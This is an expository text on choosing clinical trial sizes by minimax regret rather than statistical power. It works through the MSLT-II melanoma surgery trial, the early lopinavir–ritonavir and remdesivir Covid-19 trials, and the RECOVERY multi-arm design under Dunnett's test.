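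| Difference in the power calculation | Patients per arm for 80% power | Maximum regret of the test | Patients per arm for 90% power | Maximum regret of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,236 | 0.0167 | 1,711 | 0.0144 |
| 0.10 | 309 | 0.0338 | 427 | 0.0291 |
| 0.15 | 137 | 0.0501 | 189 | 0.0417 |

Raising power from 80% to 90% at a difference of 10 points takes 38% more patients. The larger trial halves the expected regret at that difference, from 0.02 to 0.01, but it lowers the maximum expected regret, which occurs at another difference, by only 14%.

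With 80% power, the test's maximum regret is always about a third of the difference the designer chose. Maximum regret depends more on the decision rule than on the power. If doctors applied the empirical success rule to the same 309 patients per arm, maximum regret would be about 0.007.

### A trial of surgery for melanoma

Melanoma, a skin cancer, usually spreads first to the sentinel lymph nodes, the ones into which the tumour area drains. Surgeons remove and examine these nodes. If they contain cancer, the surgeon can either remove the remaining nodes in the region, an operation called completion dissection, or leave them in place and watch them with ultrasound. Dissection may remove cancer that has already spread further, but it can cause lymphedema, a chronic swelling.

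The second Multicenter Selective Lymphadenectomy Trial, MSLT-II, compared the two options at 63 centres. At the time, doctors usually recommended dissection. Faries, Thompson and colleagues (2017) explain in *Completion Dissection or Observation for Sentinel-Node Metastasis in Melanoma* that they planned to recruit 1,925 patients, which would give the trial 83% power to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in survival. Between December 2004 and March 2014 they randomized 1,939 patients, 971 to dissection and 968 to observation.

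Manski and Tetenov (2019), in *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*, redid the calculation with regret. Their earlier sample sizes assumed that only one outcome matters, which is a poor assumption when one option is an operation with a serious side effect. They therefore gave a patient a welfare of 1 for surviving three years and 0 otherwise, and subtracted *h* = 0.2 if the patient developed lymphedema after dissection. The value of *h* came from a study in which patients rated how much lymphedema affected their lives. Average welfare under the two options is then

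$$W_{\text{obs}}=\Pr(\text{survive}\mid\text{obs}),\qquad W_{\text{dis}}=\Pr(\text{survive}\mid\text{dis})-0.2\,\Pr(\text{lymphedema}\mid\text{dis})$$

Manski and Tetenov based the tolerance on the investigators' own plan. A power of 83% means a 17% chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, so they inferred that the investigators found an expected regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085 acceptable.

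They then searched for the highest regret of the empirical success rule over every possible combination of survival and lymphedema rates. This is harder than searching over two recovery rates because the regret function has several peaks. They used both a normal approximation and simulated annealing, which is a random search that can escape from a lower peak. The two methods agreed closely above 100 patients per arm. Maximum regret was above 0.0085 with 243 patients per arm and below it with 244 per arm, or 488 in total.

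The formula for one noisy estimate gives the same answer. At the worst point, the estimated difference in welfare has a standard error of about √(0.61/*n*). With 244 patients per arm, that is 0.05, and multiplying by 0.170 gives 0.0085. (The 0.170 is the constant from the normal model and matches the investigators' 17% by coincidence.) By ordinary standards such a trial would be far too small, because with a standard error of 5 points, a two-sided 5% test would detect a welfare difference of 5 points only 17% of the time. With the same difference, doctors using the empirical success rule would choose the better option 84% of the time.

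The calculation is also conservative, because no doctor would think the worst state likely. In that state, about 47% of patients survive under observation and 53% survive after dissection. Everyone who dies after dissection has lymphedema, and no one who survives it does. Ruling out such states can only reduce the number of patients needed. If the investigators had known that about 86% of patients would survive and that a quarter would get lymphedema after dissection, roughly 100 patients per arm would have met the same tolerance.

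### What the investigators found

The monitoring board released the main results after the third interim analysis, when it judged that a significant difference in survival was unlikely to emerge. Faries and colleagues found that after three years, 86% of patients in each group had not died of melanoma. Lymphedema affected 24.1% of patients in the dissection group and 6.3% in the observation group. Of these cases, 64% were mild, 33% moderate and 3% severe.

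With *h* = 0.2 and survival equal, lymphedema lowers average welfare by 0.048 after dissection and 0.013 under observation. Manski and Tetenov had assumed that observation has no side effects, which was slightly too favourable, but observation is still better by about 0.036. If the true rates equalled those in the trial, and lymphedema were unrelated to survival, doctors with data on 488 patients would choose observation about 87% of the time, with an expected regret of 0.005. With data on 1,939 patients, they would choose it about 99% of the time, with an expected regret of 0.0005. The larger trial would therefore save the equivalent of about four lives per 1,000 future patients.

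The welfare function leaves out the main benefit of dissection. After three years, 92% of the dissection group had no recurrence in the regional lymph nodes, against 77% of the observation group. A patient who considered such a recurrence more than about 0.24 times as bad as death would do better with dissection, because 0.24 times the 15-point difference offsets the 0.036. This is not an extreme view, since lymphedema is counted as 0.2 times as bad as death. Faries and colleagues urge caution about the secondary outcomes, but a larger sample would not settle the choice for all patients if some place recurrence above this threshold and others below it.

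### Who sets the tolerance

Halving ε quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, so the choice of ε matters a great deal. Manski thinks clinical researchers concerned with patient care should set it, and he again suggests the smallest clinically important difference. But in MSLT-II that difference was 0.05, not 0.0085, and using it as ε would have led to a trial with about eight patients per arm.

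The investigators never stated a tolerance for regret, and the 0.0085 is their design's regret at a single effect size. The maximum for the same design is about twice as high. A trial with 83% power at 5 points has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the normal model then gives a two-sided 5% test a maximum regret of 0.0176, at a survival difference of 2.8 points. The plan for MSLT-II can therefore justify at least three tolerances:

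| Source of the tolerance | ε | Patients per arm under the empirical success rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest important difference in survival | 0.05 | about 8 |
| Maximum regret of the investigators' design and test | 0.0176 | about 57 |
| Regret of that design at a difference of 5 points | 0.0085 | 244 |

Manski and Tetenov used the strictest of these, so the objection that they inferred the tolerance from one effect size is not by itself a reason for a larger trial. The objection does show that 488 is a weak estimate of what the investigators needed, since the investigators may have had no view about expected losses or may have cared more about one kind of error than the other.

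The tolerance should also depend on how many people the decision affects. With 969 patients per arm, the empirical success rule has a maximum regret of about 0.0043, half the tolerance. For every 10,000 future patients, the extra 1,451 participants would reduce the worst-case loss by the equivalent of 42 lives. A health service expecting to treat tens of thousands might think that worth the money, but one expecting to treat a few hundred probably would not. A fixed ε per patient reflects neither the number of future patients nor the cost of enrolling participants, which research on simulation does take into account.

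The smaller trial has the advantage of speed. Enrolment in MSLT-II was slow at first, with 119 patients in about the first 14 months, but the investigators would have enrolled 488 patients years before 2014. In the meantime, dissection remained the usual recommendation, and about one in four patients who had it developed lymphedema.

Another possibility is to choose the sample size by minimax regret, without any ε. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) examines this for "test-and-roll" experiments, in which a company or health service tries two options on part of a fixed population and gives the apparent winner to everyone else. Regret here includes the losses of participants who get the worse option during the test. If the difference between the options has no known limit, these losses have no limit either, so the worst-case regret is infinite at every sample size and the criterion cannot rank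 the sizes. Setting an upper limit on the difference gives an answer, but the paper finds that the answer varies substantially with the limit. Instead of looking for a single best size, it recommends finding the admissible ones, those for which no other size does at least as well in every state and better in some.

Manski and Tetenov avoid the infinite worst case because their outcomes lie within known limits and they count only future patients. But they still have to choose ε, which the theory does not supply, and their sample size is about as sensitive to ε as the minimax-regret sample size is to the assumed limit on the effect.

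### Rare harms and separate groups of patients

Besides choosing the option with the better average, doctors use large trials to find rare harms. If a treatment kills one patient in 1,000 through a side effect, there is a 78% chance that no such death occurs among 244 patients. With the 971 patients in the dissection arm of MSLT-II, the chance is still 38%, so the larger trial would not have reliably found such a harm either.

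The regret criterion gives such a harm little weight because it lowers average survival by only 0.001, about an eighth of the tolerance. That is reasonable if the tolerance is right, but the side effect would still kill 1,000 people if a million took the treatment. In *Smaller clinical trials for decision making*, Graves, Barnett and colleagues (2018) also argue for smaller trials, but accept that rare events with serious consequences could call for larger trials than the usual power calculation gives, especially for new drugs.

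Choosing separately for different groups of patients also takes more data. Manski and Tetenov distinguish two aims. A designer who wants ε-optimality within every group treats each as a separate population, so every group needs the same number of patients however rare it is. A designer who only wants to limit average regret over the whole population can sample the rarer groups less. A group with population share *P* and *n* patients per arm adds regret in proportion to *P*/√*n*. An extra patient per arm reduces this by an amount proportional to *P*/*n*^(3/2), and the total is lowest when this amount is the same for every group. Hence

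$$n\propto P^{2/3}$$

If two groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, the designer should take about 72% of the sample from the larger group and 28% from the smaller. The smaller group gets more than its share because an extra patient reduces uncertainty more in a group with few patients. Manski and Tetenov derived these percentages from their upper bounds on regret. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) proves that a similar allocation, with extra patients for groups whose outcomes vary more, is nearly minimax-regret when estimates are normally distributed.

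In MSLT-II, this could account for the whole difference between the two sample sizes. If doctors had wanted to choose separately for four equally common groups, knowing nothing about how the effects were related, they would have needed 4 × 488 = 1,952 patients to keep average regret within 0.0085. Faries and colleagues compared subgroups by sex, age, tumour thickness, ulceration and the number and location of positive nodes, and found none that clearly benefited from dissection. But they had not designed the trial to choose separately for each group. Few of their patients had large deposits of cancer in the sentinel node, which they acknowledge limits confidence in the results for such patients.

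### Persuading other doctors

All the small sample sizes depend on doctors choosing the treatment with the better average result. If doctors instead wait for a significant difference, using a two-sided 5% test of average welfare, a trial with 244 patients per arm has a maximum regret of about 0.051, six times the tolerance of 0.0085. Meeting the tolerance would take about 8,900 patients per arm, so by this standard MSLT-II was much too small.

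DeCOG-SLT, a trial at 41 German centres, had already compared the same two options in 483 patients, almost exactly the proposed size. *Selective Sentinel Node Dissection in Melanoma with Trends and Future Directions* gives its final hazard ratio for distant spread or death as 1.08, meaning the rate was 8% higher after dissection, with a 90% confidence interval from 17% lower to 39% higher. Doctors using the empirical success rule would have chosen observation, and allowing for lymphedema would have strengthened the case for it. Faries and colleagues thought the German trial too small and its follow-up too short for definitive conclusions. In their own trial, the adjusted hazard ratio for death from melanoma was also 1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 1.34. The match is partly luck because the two trials measured different outcomes, but the larger trial mainly added precision.

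Precision seems to have mattered to doctors. Daniel Coit of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, who had served on the trial's advisory board, wrote that the MSLT-II findings "should be construed as practice changing", according to The Hospitalist's *Results should change practice line*. He reached this conclusion even though the difference in survival was not significant. A strict significance rule with dissection as the standard treatment would have kept dissection. Coit's conclusion makes more sense if the operation's benefits must outweigh its side effects, as they must when welfare includes those effects.

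Large trials may persuade clinicians when small ones do not, but not always quickly. Graves and colleagues cite research on streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown a more than 97.5% probability that it reduced deaths. By 1988, researchers had run 36 trials with 36,974 patients and reached the same conclusion. Graves and colleagues observe that some clinicians change their practice only when the evidence is overwhelming.

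Their own case study is a 710-patient trial of text messages that encouraged heart patients to exercise, eat better and stop smoking. They drew random samples of 100 to 700 patients from its data, 500 at each size. Most samples showed a significant difference in cholesterol only when they included 500 or more patients, and about 30% of the 700-patient samples still showed none. An economic analysis favoured the programme in every sample, including those of 100.

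This is weaker evidence than it looks. All the samples came from a trial with a favourable result, so they can't be used to estimate how often a new trial of 100 patients would mislead. Much of the economic analysis also drew on outside data, which stayed the same at every sample size. Graves and colleagues warn that small trials with positive results may overestimate the benefit, and that the text-message trial may have done so.

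Manski and Tetenov's proposal seems to have drawn little direct criticism in print and found little use. The University of Bristol's research portal lists 35 citations for the 2016 paper. Manski blames the limited use on poor statistical training in medical schools, consulting statisticians who reject departures from convention, and funders, journals and regulators that almost require researchers to follow it. If he is right, a designer who runs a small trial today cannot count on readers to use the decision rule under which that trial is large enough.

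### Patients outside the trial

All these calculations assume that the participants are a random sample of the patients whom doctors will later treat. Manski and Tetenov also consider what happens if a fraction κ of those patients can never enter the trial and the designer knows nothing about how they respond. The bound on the empirical success rule's regret becomes

$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{0.43\,M}{\sqrt n}+\kappa M$$

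More participants shrink the first term but not the second, so this bound can guarantee ε-optimality only if κ*M* is below ε. For a binary outcome and ε = 0.05, the bound requires 74 patients per arm if everyone can take part and 197 if 2% cannot.

The bound may overstate the problem, but maximum regret cannot fall below a certain level here, for the same reason as with a biased estimate. Suppose the two treatments work equally well for people who can enter the trial. Among the rest, a fraction κ of future patients, either every patient recovers on the new treatment and none on the old, or the reverse. The trial data look the same in both cases, so doctors can do no better than toss a coin, which gives an expected regret of κ/2. For survival alone, this exceeds the MSLT-II tolerance of 0.0085 when more than 1.7% of future patients are outside the group that the investigators could sample.

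In practice many more are outside it. MSLT-II was open only to people aged 18 to 75 who were in good general health and, melanoma aside, were expected to live at least ten years. *New paradigm for stage III melanoma* describes the participants as highly selected, with very little cancer in their sentinel nodes. Doctors nevertheless extended the conclusion to others. *National Evaluation of the Management of Melanoma Patients* examined American patients with two or more positive sentinel nodes, whom the trials seldom included. The share who had dissection fell from 73% in 2012 to 14% in 2021. The trials may not explain all of this fall, because immunotherapy use rose from 38% to 76% over the same period.

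Of the 1,269 patients the German investigators found with cancer in their sentinel nodes, only 483 joined the randomized comparison, leaving out 62%. With no assumptions about the patients left out, the floor would be 0.31 and the trial would be almost worthless, so anyone who uses its results must assume that the effect is similar in those patients. If the effect on survival can differ between the two groups by up to *g*, the floor is κ*g*/2, and to keep it within 0.0085, *g* can be at most 2.7 percentage points. Enrolling some of the patients left out would relax this requirement, but enrolling more patients like those who joined would not.

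## The 2020 lopinavir–ritonavir trial: significance against the better average

In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors had to choose treatments using trials much smaller than MSLT-II. One of the earliest trials tested adding lopinavir–ritonavir, a pair of HIV drugs, to standard hospital care. Fewer patients died in the group given the drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the investigators reported no benefit. After this trial, a doctor following a significance rule would have withheld the drugs, while one following the empirical success rule would have prescribed them.

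### Nineteen deaths against twenty-five

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Trial of Lopinavir–Ritonavir in Adults Hospitalized with Severe Covid-19*, enrolled 199 patients at a hospital in Wuhan between 18 January and 3 February 2020. They randomly assigned 99 to the drugs plus standard care and 100 to standard care alone. Within 28 days, 19 patients in the drug group (19.2%) and 25 in the standard-care group (25.0%) had died. Mortality was 5.8 percentage points lower in the drug group, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.3 points lower to 5.7 points higher.

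Mortality was a secondary outcome. The primary outcome was the time until a patient left hospital or improved by two steps on a seven-step scale. The investigators had planned for 160 patients, enough for 80% power to detect a difference of eight days. They reached that number quickly but judged the trial underpowered, so they kept enrolling until another antiviral drug, remdesivir, became available for testing. The median time to improvement was 16 days in both groups. Patients on the drugs improved at a rate 31% higher overall, but the confidence interval ranged from 5% lower to 80% higher.

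Cao and colleagues concluded that "no benefit was observed with lopinavir–ritonavir treatment beyond standard care". In the next sentence they wrote that future trials might confirm or exclude a benefit. The two statements are consistent only if the first means they found no *significant* benefit.

*Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* (Yin, Zhang and Jin, 2020) reanalysed the deaths and found a p-value of 0.32. If the drugs had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear in about a third of such trials. The result is weak evidence of a benefit and gives no reason to believe that the effect is zero. The confidence interval includes both zero and a fall in mortality from 25% to 8%. Under a normal approximation, the observed difference is about 1.3 times as probable if the drugs save ten patients in 100 as if they do nothing.

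The trial was too small to show anything but a very large effect on survival. With 25 deaths under standard care, the difference would have been significant only if 13 or fewer patients in the drug group had died, about half the death rate. Manski and Tetenov point out that American treatment guidelines nevertheless cited the lack of significance when they recommended against using the drugs outside clinical trials.

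The trial's other results were mixed. Patients on the drugs spent less time in intensive care (a median of 6 days against 11) and had fewer serious adverse events (19 against 32). But the drugs were supposed to work by stopping the virus, and the amount of virus in throat swabs fell no faster in the patients who took them. Everyone involved knew who was receiving the drugs, which could have influenced decisions about discharge but is less likely to have affected deaths. About 14% of the patients on the drugs stopped taking them early, mostly because of nausea, diarrhoea and similar side effects.

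Yin and colleagues also criticised the decision to enrol 39 extra patients, which they attribute to the lack of a significant result at 160. They calculate that an unplanned extension of this kind raises the probability of a Type I error from 5% to 7.1%. Doctors who follow the empirical success rule don't have to limit Type I errors, and they benefit from the extension because the better average is a more reliable guide with 199 patients than with 160. The extra patients may change which group has the lower death rate, especially if the two rates are close at 160. Yin and colleagues recommend death as the main outcome for trials in patients this ill, and Manski and Tetenov used it in their analysis.

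### Seven possible mortality rates

Manski and Tetenov calculated how often each decision rule would lead doctors to the wrong treatment over many repetitions of a trial this size. They set mortality under standard care at 25% and varied mortality with the drugs from 10% to 40%. For the significance rule, they used a two-sided 5% test.

| Mortality with the drugs | Significance rule: error probability | Significance rule: expected regret | Empirical success rule: error probability | Empirical success rule: expected regret |
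|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | below 0.01% | 0.0000 | 1.1% | 0.0016 |
| 35% | 0.02% | 0.0000 | 5.7% | 0.0057 |
| 30% | 0.3% | 0.0002 | 20.4% | 0.0102 |
| 25% | no error possible | 0 | no error possible | 0 |
| 20% | 86.8% | 0.0434 | 21.2% | 0.0106 |
| 15% | 57.4% | 0.0574 | 4.2% | 0.0042 |
| 10% | 18.9% | 0.0284 | 0.3% | 0.0004 |

If the drugs cut mortality to 15%, doctors following the significance rule fail to adopt them after 57.4% of trials. Each error causes 10 additional deaths per 100 patients, so expected regret is 0.0574, or about 57 deaths per 1,000 patients. If the drugs cut mortality only to 20%, doctors err more often, after 86.8% of trials, but each error causes half as many additional deaths, so expected regret falls to 0.0434. The rule would appear to do worse in the second case if judged only by its error rate.

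The significance rule does better when the drugs are harmful. If they raise mortality by five percentage points, to 30%, doctors following the empirical success rule adopt them after one trial in five, which leads on average to about 10 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Under the significance rule, the average is 0.2 per 1,000. If the drugs instead lower mortality by five points, the empirical success rule saves 33 more lives per 1,000 than the significance rule. A doctor who considered only these two possibilities should prefer the significance rule if the probability of harm is above 77%.

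Manski and Tetenov saw no reason to favour standard care here, because doctors had improvised it in an emergency and had not shown that it worked well. Drug regulators have other reasons for treating the two kinds of error differently, which a later section covers.

### How the state space affects the result

The highest expected regret in the table is 0.0574 for the significance rule and 0.0106 for the empirical success rule. Manski and Tetenov then searched over every pair of mortality rates between 0 and 100%. With 100 patients in each group, maximum regret is 0.0705 for the significance rule and 0.0120 for the empirical success rule. A trial would need 4,000 patients in each group to reduce the significance rule's maximum regret to 0.0115.

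Neither rule reaches its maximum regret near the mortality rates that Cao and colleagues observed. Regret under the significance rule is highest when mortality is 66% with standard care and 55% with the drugs, and doctors then wrongly keep standard care after 62% of trials. Regret under the empirical success rule is highest when the rates are 53% and 47%, whichever treatment has the higher rate, and doctors then choose the worse treatment after 23% of trials.

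Regret is highest in these states because deaths are most variable, and trials therefore least precise, when mortality is near 50%. In the normal model described earlier, the maximum regret of a two-sided 5% test is 1.026 times the standard error of the estimated difference. With 100 patients per group, that standard error is about 6.9 percentage points at mortality rates of 66% and 55%, but about 5.7 points at 25% and 16%. The maximum regret of 0.0705 therefore applies to a disease that kills about two thirds of hospital patients under standard care, and no one thought Covid-19 was that deadly.

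The obvious remedy is to leave such states out. Manski and Tetenov do not calculate the result, but the normal approximation gives a good idea of it. The first row of the next table has their exact figures, and the other rows are approximate.

| States considered possible | Maximum regret, significance rule | Maximum regret, empirical success rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any two mortality rates | 0.0705 | 0.0120 |
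| Standard care at 25%, any rate with the drugs | 0.059 | 0.011 |
| Any two rates at most 5 points apart | 0.045 | 0.012 |
| Any two rates at most 2 points apart | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Drugs lower mortality by at most 1.2 points but may raise it by any amount | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Fixing standard-care mortality at 25% lowers both rules' maximum regret only slightly, and the significance rule's is still more than five times as large. The objection that the worst state is unrealistic is correct, but it does not much weaken the comparison.

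Limiting the size of the effect makes far more difference. Most of the significance rule's regret comes from missing benefits of around 10 points, and few drugs reduce deaths by that much. If the effect cannot exceed 2 points in either direction, the ratio of the two rules' regrets falls from about six to about two and a half. With still smaller limits it approaches two, because doctors following the significance rule miss nearly every benefit, while those following the empirical success rule miss about half.

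If the drugs could save at most one patient in 100 but might kill up to five, the ranking would reverse and the significance rule would have the lower maximum regret. The last row of the table shows roughly where the two rules have equal maximum regret. However, a decision maker who believed the drugs' effects were limited in this way would hardly need a trial of this size, because never adopting the drugs would do about as well as the test.

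Narrowing the state space risks excluding the true state. Cao and colleagues mention that the first descriptive studies of hospital patients had reported mortality of 11% to 14.5%. An investigator who relied on those studies might have ruled out any rate above 15%, which would reduce the significance rule's maximum regret to about 0.046. But the trial enrolled sicker patients, and a quarter of those on standard care died. Manski and Tetenov include every logically possible state, which avoids this mistake but lets implausible states determine the answer.

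### What larger trials found

The next large trial of lopinavir–ritonavir was part of RECOVERY, a British trial that tested several Covid-19 treatments at once. *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Horby, Mafham and colleagues, 2020) reports that 374 of 1,616 patients on the drugs died within 28 days (23.1%), compared with 767 of 3,424 on usual care (22.4%). On these figures, mortality was 0.7 percentage points higher with the drugs, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher. The Wuhan trial's 5.8-point benefit is well outside that range.

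The World Health Organization's Solidarity trial had a similar result. In its interim results, reported in *Repurposed antiviral drugs for Covid-19* in December 2020, 148 of 1,399 patients on lopinavir and 146 of 1,372 controls died, about 10.6% of each group.

Patients in RECOVERY started treatment a median of 8 days after their first symptoms, compared with 13 in Wuhan, and about a quarter of them needed no oxygen. Cao and colleagues had hoped that earlier treatment might work better, so the earlier start should if anything have favoured the drugs. Horby and colleagues found similar results in every subgroup they had planned to examine. They enrolled very few patients on ventilators, so their trial is less informative about the sickest patients.

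The first large trial of remdesivir, ACTT-1, had 1,062 patients. In the preliminary report of May 2020, 14-day mortality was 7.1% with remdesivir and 11.9% with a placebo. Manski and Tetenov observed that the investigators drew a conclusion about recovery time, which was significantly shorter with remdesivir, but not about mortality, where the difference narrowly missed significance. *Therapeutic Effectiveness and Safety of Repurposing Drugs for the Treatment of COVID-19* reports that in the final results the death rate was 27% lower with remdesivir, but the confidence interval still ran from 48% lower to 3% higher.

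At first, Solidarity seemed to contradict this. Its interim report listed remdesivir among four drugs with "little or no effect", and the death rate on remdesivir was only 5% lower than in the control group. In the final report, *Remdesivir and three other drugs for hospitalised patients with COVID-19* (2022), 14.5% of 4,146 patients on remdesivir had died, compared with 15.6% of 4,129 controls, a difference that was still not significant.

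*Effects of remdesivir in patients hospitalised with COVID-19* (Amstutz, Speich and colleagues, 2023) then combined the individual records of 10,480 patients from eight trials. Within 28 days, 12.5% of patients died with remdesivir and 14.1% without it, and the difference was just significant after adjustment for age and severity (p = 0.045). The benefit appeared in patients who needed no oxygen or only a low flow, whose mortality was 9.1% with remdesivir and 11.2% without. The result was inconclusive for patients on ventilators or high-flow oxygen, whose mortality was 30.0% with remdesivir and 28.5% without.

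The pooled difference of 1.6 points is a third of the 4.8 points in the first report from ACTT-1. Part of the gap may be due to chance in ACTT-1's randomization. The final Solidarity report notes that 42% of that trial's remdesivir group were at higher risk when they enrolled, versus 49% of the placebo group. The drug with the better average in a trial can therefore be the better drug even when the trial greatly exaggerates its advantage.

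Suppose the pooled rates of 12.5% and 14.1% are correct. After a trial the size of ACTT-1, doctors following the empirical success rule would choose remdesivir about 78% of the time, with an expected regret of 0.0035. Doctors who waited for a significant difference in mortality would choose it about 12% of the time, with an expected regret of 0.014. A trial would need about 14,000 patients to have 80% power to detect a difference this small, more than all the remdesivir trials together had enrolled.

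A doctor who waited for a statistically significant effect on mortality would have waited until 2023, almost three years after the first report. Few doctors waited, because regulators had approved the drug on the evidence about recovery time. According to the final Solidarity report, the imbalance between the groups had inflated that evidence.

### What one outcome can show

With hindsight, the empirical success rule selected a useless or slightly harmful treatment in the case of lopinavir–ritonavir and a modestly useful one in the case of remdesivir. Neither outcome is strong evidence for or against the rule. If the rates in RECOVERY, 23.1% and 22.4%, are exactly right, the drugs would have the better average about 45% of the time in a trial the size of the one in Wuhan. Manski and Tetenov's calculations already allow for frequent errors in such a near-tie, so an actual error there is not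 evidence against them. Likewise, the right decision under the significance rule is not evidence for that rule, since doctors following it would usually have kept standard care even if the drugs had saved five patients in 100.

The two drugs are also a poor sample because Manski and Tetenov chose them after seeing the trial results. In both cases, the new treatment had the better average but the difference was not statistically significant. A fair comparison of the rules on past evidence would need many treatments, chosen without regard to their first trial results, and good later estimates of each one's effect.

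Later trials can, however, show how much was at stake. If RECOVERY's interval applies to patients like those in Wuhan, giving the drugs to 1,000 of them would cause at most about 32 extra deaths, with a best estimate of 7, and withholding the drugs would cause at most about 17. The later evidence rules out benefits of 5 or 10 points for this pair of drugs, which are the cases where the significance rule does very badly. At RECOVERY's rates, expected regret in a trial of 199 patients is about 0.003 for the empirical success rule and 0.0001 for the significance rule.

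Earlier results for several drugs can also inform the decision about the next one. In Solidarity's interim results, the differences in crude mortality between each of the four drugs and its control group ranged from 0.2 points in the drug's favour to 1.7 points against it. After seeing this, a doctor might expect the effect of another repurposed antiviral to be within a few points of zero. With a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, the Wuhan result still narrowly favours adoption, but the expected benefit falls from 5.8 points to 0.6, and the probability of any benefit is about 63%. If the doctor instead expects such drugs to raise mortality by 1 point on average, the trial would have to show a benefit of at least 8.6 points to justify adoption, more than the 5.8 observed. An expected harm of only 0.7 points is enough to reach the point where the decision changes.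 The choice depends heavily on the doctor's prior because the trial had too few patients to change it much.

Both rules also treat the decision as final, whereas doctors in March 2020 could expect more evidence soon. Manski and Tetenov acknowledge leaving this out. RECOVERY began assigning patients to lopinavir–ritonavir on 19 March, the day after Cao and colleagues published, and announced its result on 29 June. If doctors then followed the new evidence, any loss from a wrong choice in March would have lasted about 15 weeks. But RECOVERY excluded patients from this comparison if their doctors considered the drugs definitely indicated. If every British doctor had acted on the better average in March, there would have been no one left to enrol in it.

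## Five treatments at once: the RECOVERY trial design

RECOVERY tested lopinavir–ritonavir alongside several other drugs, so doctors who used its results had more than two treatments to choose from. An overall error rate counts every wrong choice equally, even though the second-best of five treatments may be almost as good as the best, while the worst may be far less effective.

Manski and Tetenov analysed the design as it stood in spring 2020. It compared standard care alone with standard care plus one of four drugs: lopinavir–ritonavir, low-dose dexamethasone (a steroid), hydroxychloroquine (a malaria drug) or azithromycin (an antibiotic). Four separate two-arm trials could show whether each drug beats standard care, but they would be a poor guide to which drug is best, because the kinds of patients, the standard care and the reported outcomes differ between trials. A multi-arm trial avoids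 these differences by randomizing one group of patients among all the treatments.

### Dunnett's test and the larger control group

The protocol called for Dunnett's test, which compares several treatments with one control. As in a two-arm test, a drug's difference from standard care is significant if it exceeds a critical value times its standard error. If four drugs all had no effect and the investigators used the ordinary two-sided 5% value of 1.96, they would have about a 17% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Dunnett's test raises the critical value to about 2.47 in this design, which lowers that chance to 5%.

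RECOVERY assigned patients in the ratio 2:1:1:1:1, with twice as many on standard care as on any one drug. The standard-care group appears in all four comparisons, so an extra patient there makes all four more precise. With *n*₀ patients on standard care and *n* on each drug, the variance of each comparison is proportional to 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*. For a fixed total of *n*₀ + 4*n* patients, this is smallest when *n*₀ = 2*n*. Dunnett recommended such an allocation in 1964, and Manski and Tetenov think the investigators may have chosen it because they planned to use his test.

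The test compares each drug with standard care but not with the other drugs. To turn it into a decision rule, Manski and Tetenov assume that doctors keep standard care if no drug is significantly better. Otherwise, doctors prescribe whichever of the significantly better drugs had the lowest death rate. Under the simpler empirical success rule, doctors prescribe whichever of the five treatments had the lowest death rate.

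### Which mistakes doctors make

Suppose the trial has 1,500 patients, with 500 on standard care and 250 on each of drugs A, B, C and D. Drug A is the best treatment, and standard care is the third best.

| | Standard care | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mortality | 25% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 35% | |
| Loss if doctors choose it | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | |
| Dunnett rule: how often doctors choose it | 25.65% | 70.60% | 3.75% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | |
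| Dunnett rule: expected loss | 0.02565 | 0 | 0.00188 | 0 | 0 | 0.0275 |
| Empirical success: how often doctors choose it | 0.02% | 92.95% | 7.03% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | |
| Empirical success: expected loss | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.00352 | 0 | 0 | 0.0035 |

Doctors choose an inferior treatment about four times as often under the Dunnett rule as under the empirical success rule, after 29% of trials compared with 7%. Expected regret is almost eight times as high, at 27.5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients compared with 3.5, because errors under the Dunnett rule also do more harm on average. Of those errors, 87% leave patients on standard care, which results in ten more deaths per 100 patients than the best treatment. Under the empirical success rule, nearly every error is a choice of drug B, which results in five more.

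Ranking rules by overall error rate can put a worse rule ahead of a better one. If doctors knew that A and B were the two best treatments and tossed a coin between them, they would err half the time. But their expected regret would be 0.025, lower than that of the Dunnett rule, which errs 29% of the time.

Doctors miss drug A so often because the test requires a large observed difference. At these death rates, a drug's observed mortality must be about 8 percentage points below that of standard care for the difference to be significant. Drug A's true advantage is 10 points, so the result won't be significant if chance lowers the observed advantage by just 2 or 3 points.

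The Dunnett rule does far better when none of the drugs works. Suppose all four raise mortality from 25% to 29%. By a normal approximation, doctors following the empirical success rule would adopt one of them after about 35% of trials, causing an average of 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Doctors following the Dunnett rule would almost never adopt one. If the four drugs have no effect on mortality, the empirical success rule still usually leads doctors to adopt one. This causes no extra deaths, but it may expose patients to side effects, which welfare would then have to include.

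### Choosing the allocation

Maximum regret can also rank trial designs. With five unknown death rates, finding the worst state takes a lot of computing. Manski and Tetenov tried 51 values for each rate and simulated 100,000 trials for every combination. They then searched more finely among states like those that had produced the highest regret, and finally simulated 100 million trials for each of the ten worst. The table compares some of their results for RECOVERY's allocation with those for an equal split of the same number of patients.

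| Total patients | Allocation | Maximum regret, Dunnett rule | Maximum regret, empirical success rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 on standard care, 100 on each drug | 0.0855 | 0.0256 |
| 600 | 120 on each treatment | 0.0859 | 0.0243 |
| 1,500 | 500 on standard care, 250 on each drug | 0.0532 | 0.0160 |
| 1,500 | 300 on each treatment | 0.0563 | 0.0153 |
| 6,000 | 2,000 on standard care, 1,000 on each drug | 0.0274 | 0.0080 |
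| 6,000 | 1,200 on each treatment | 0.0291 | 0.0076 |

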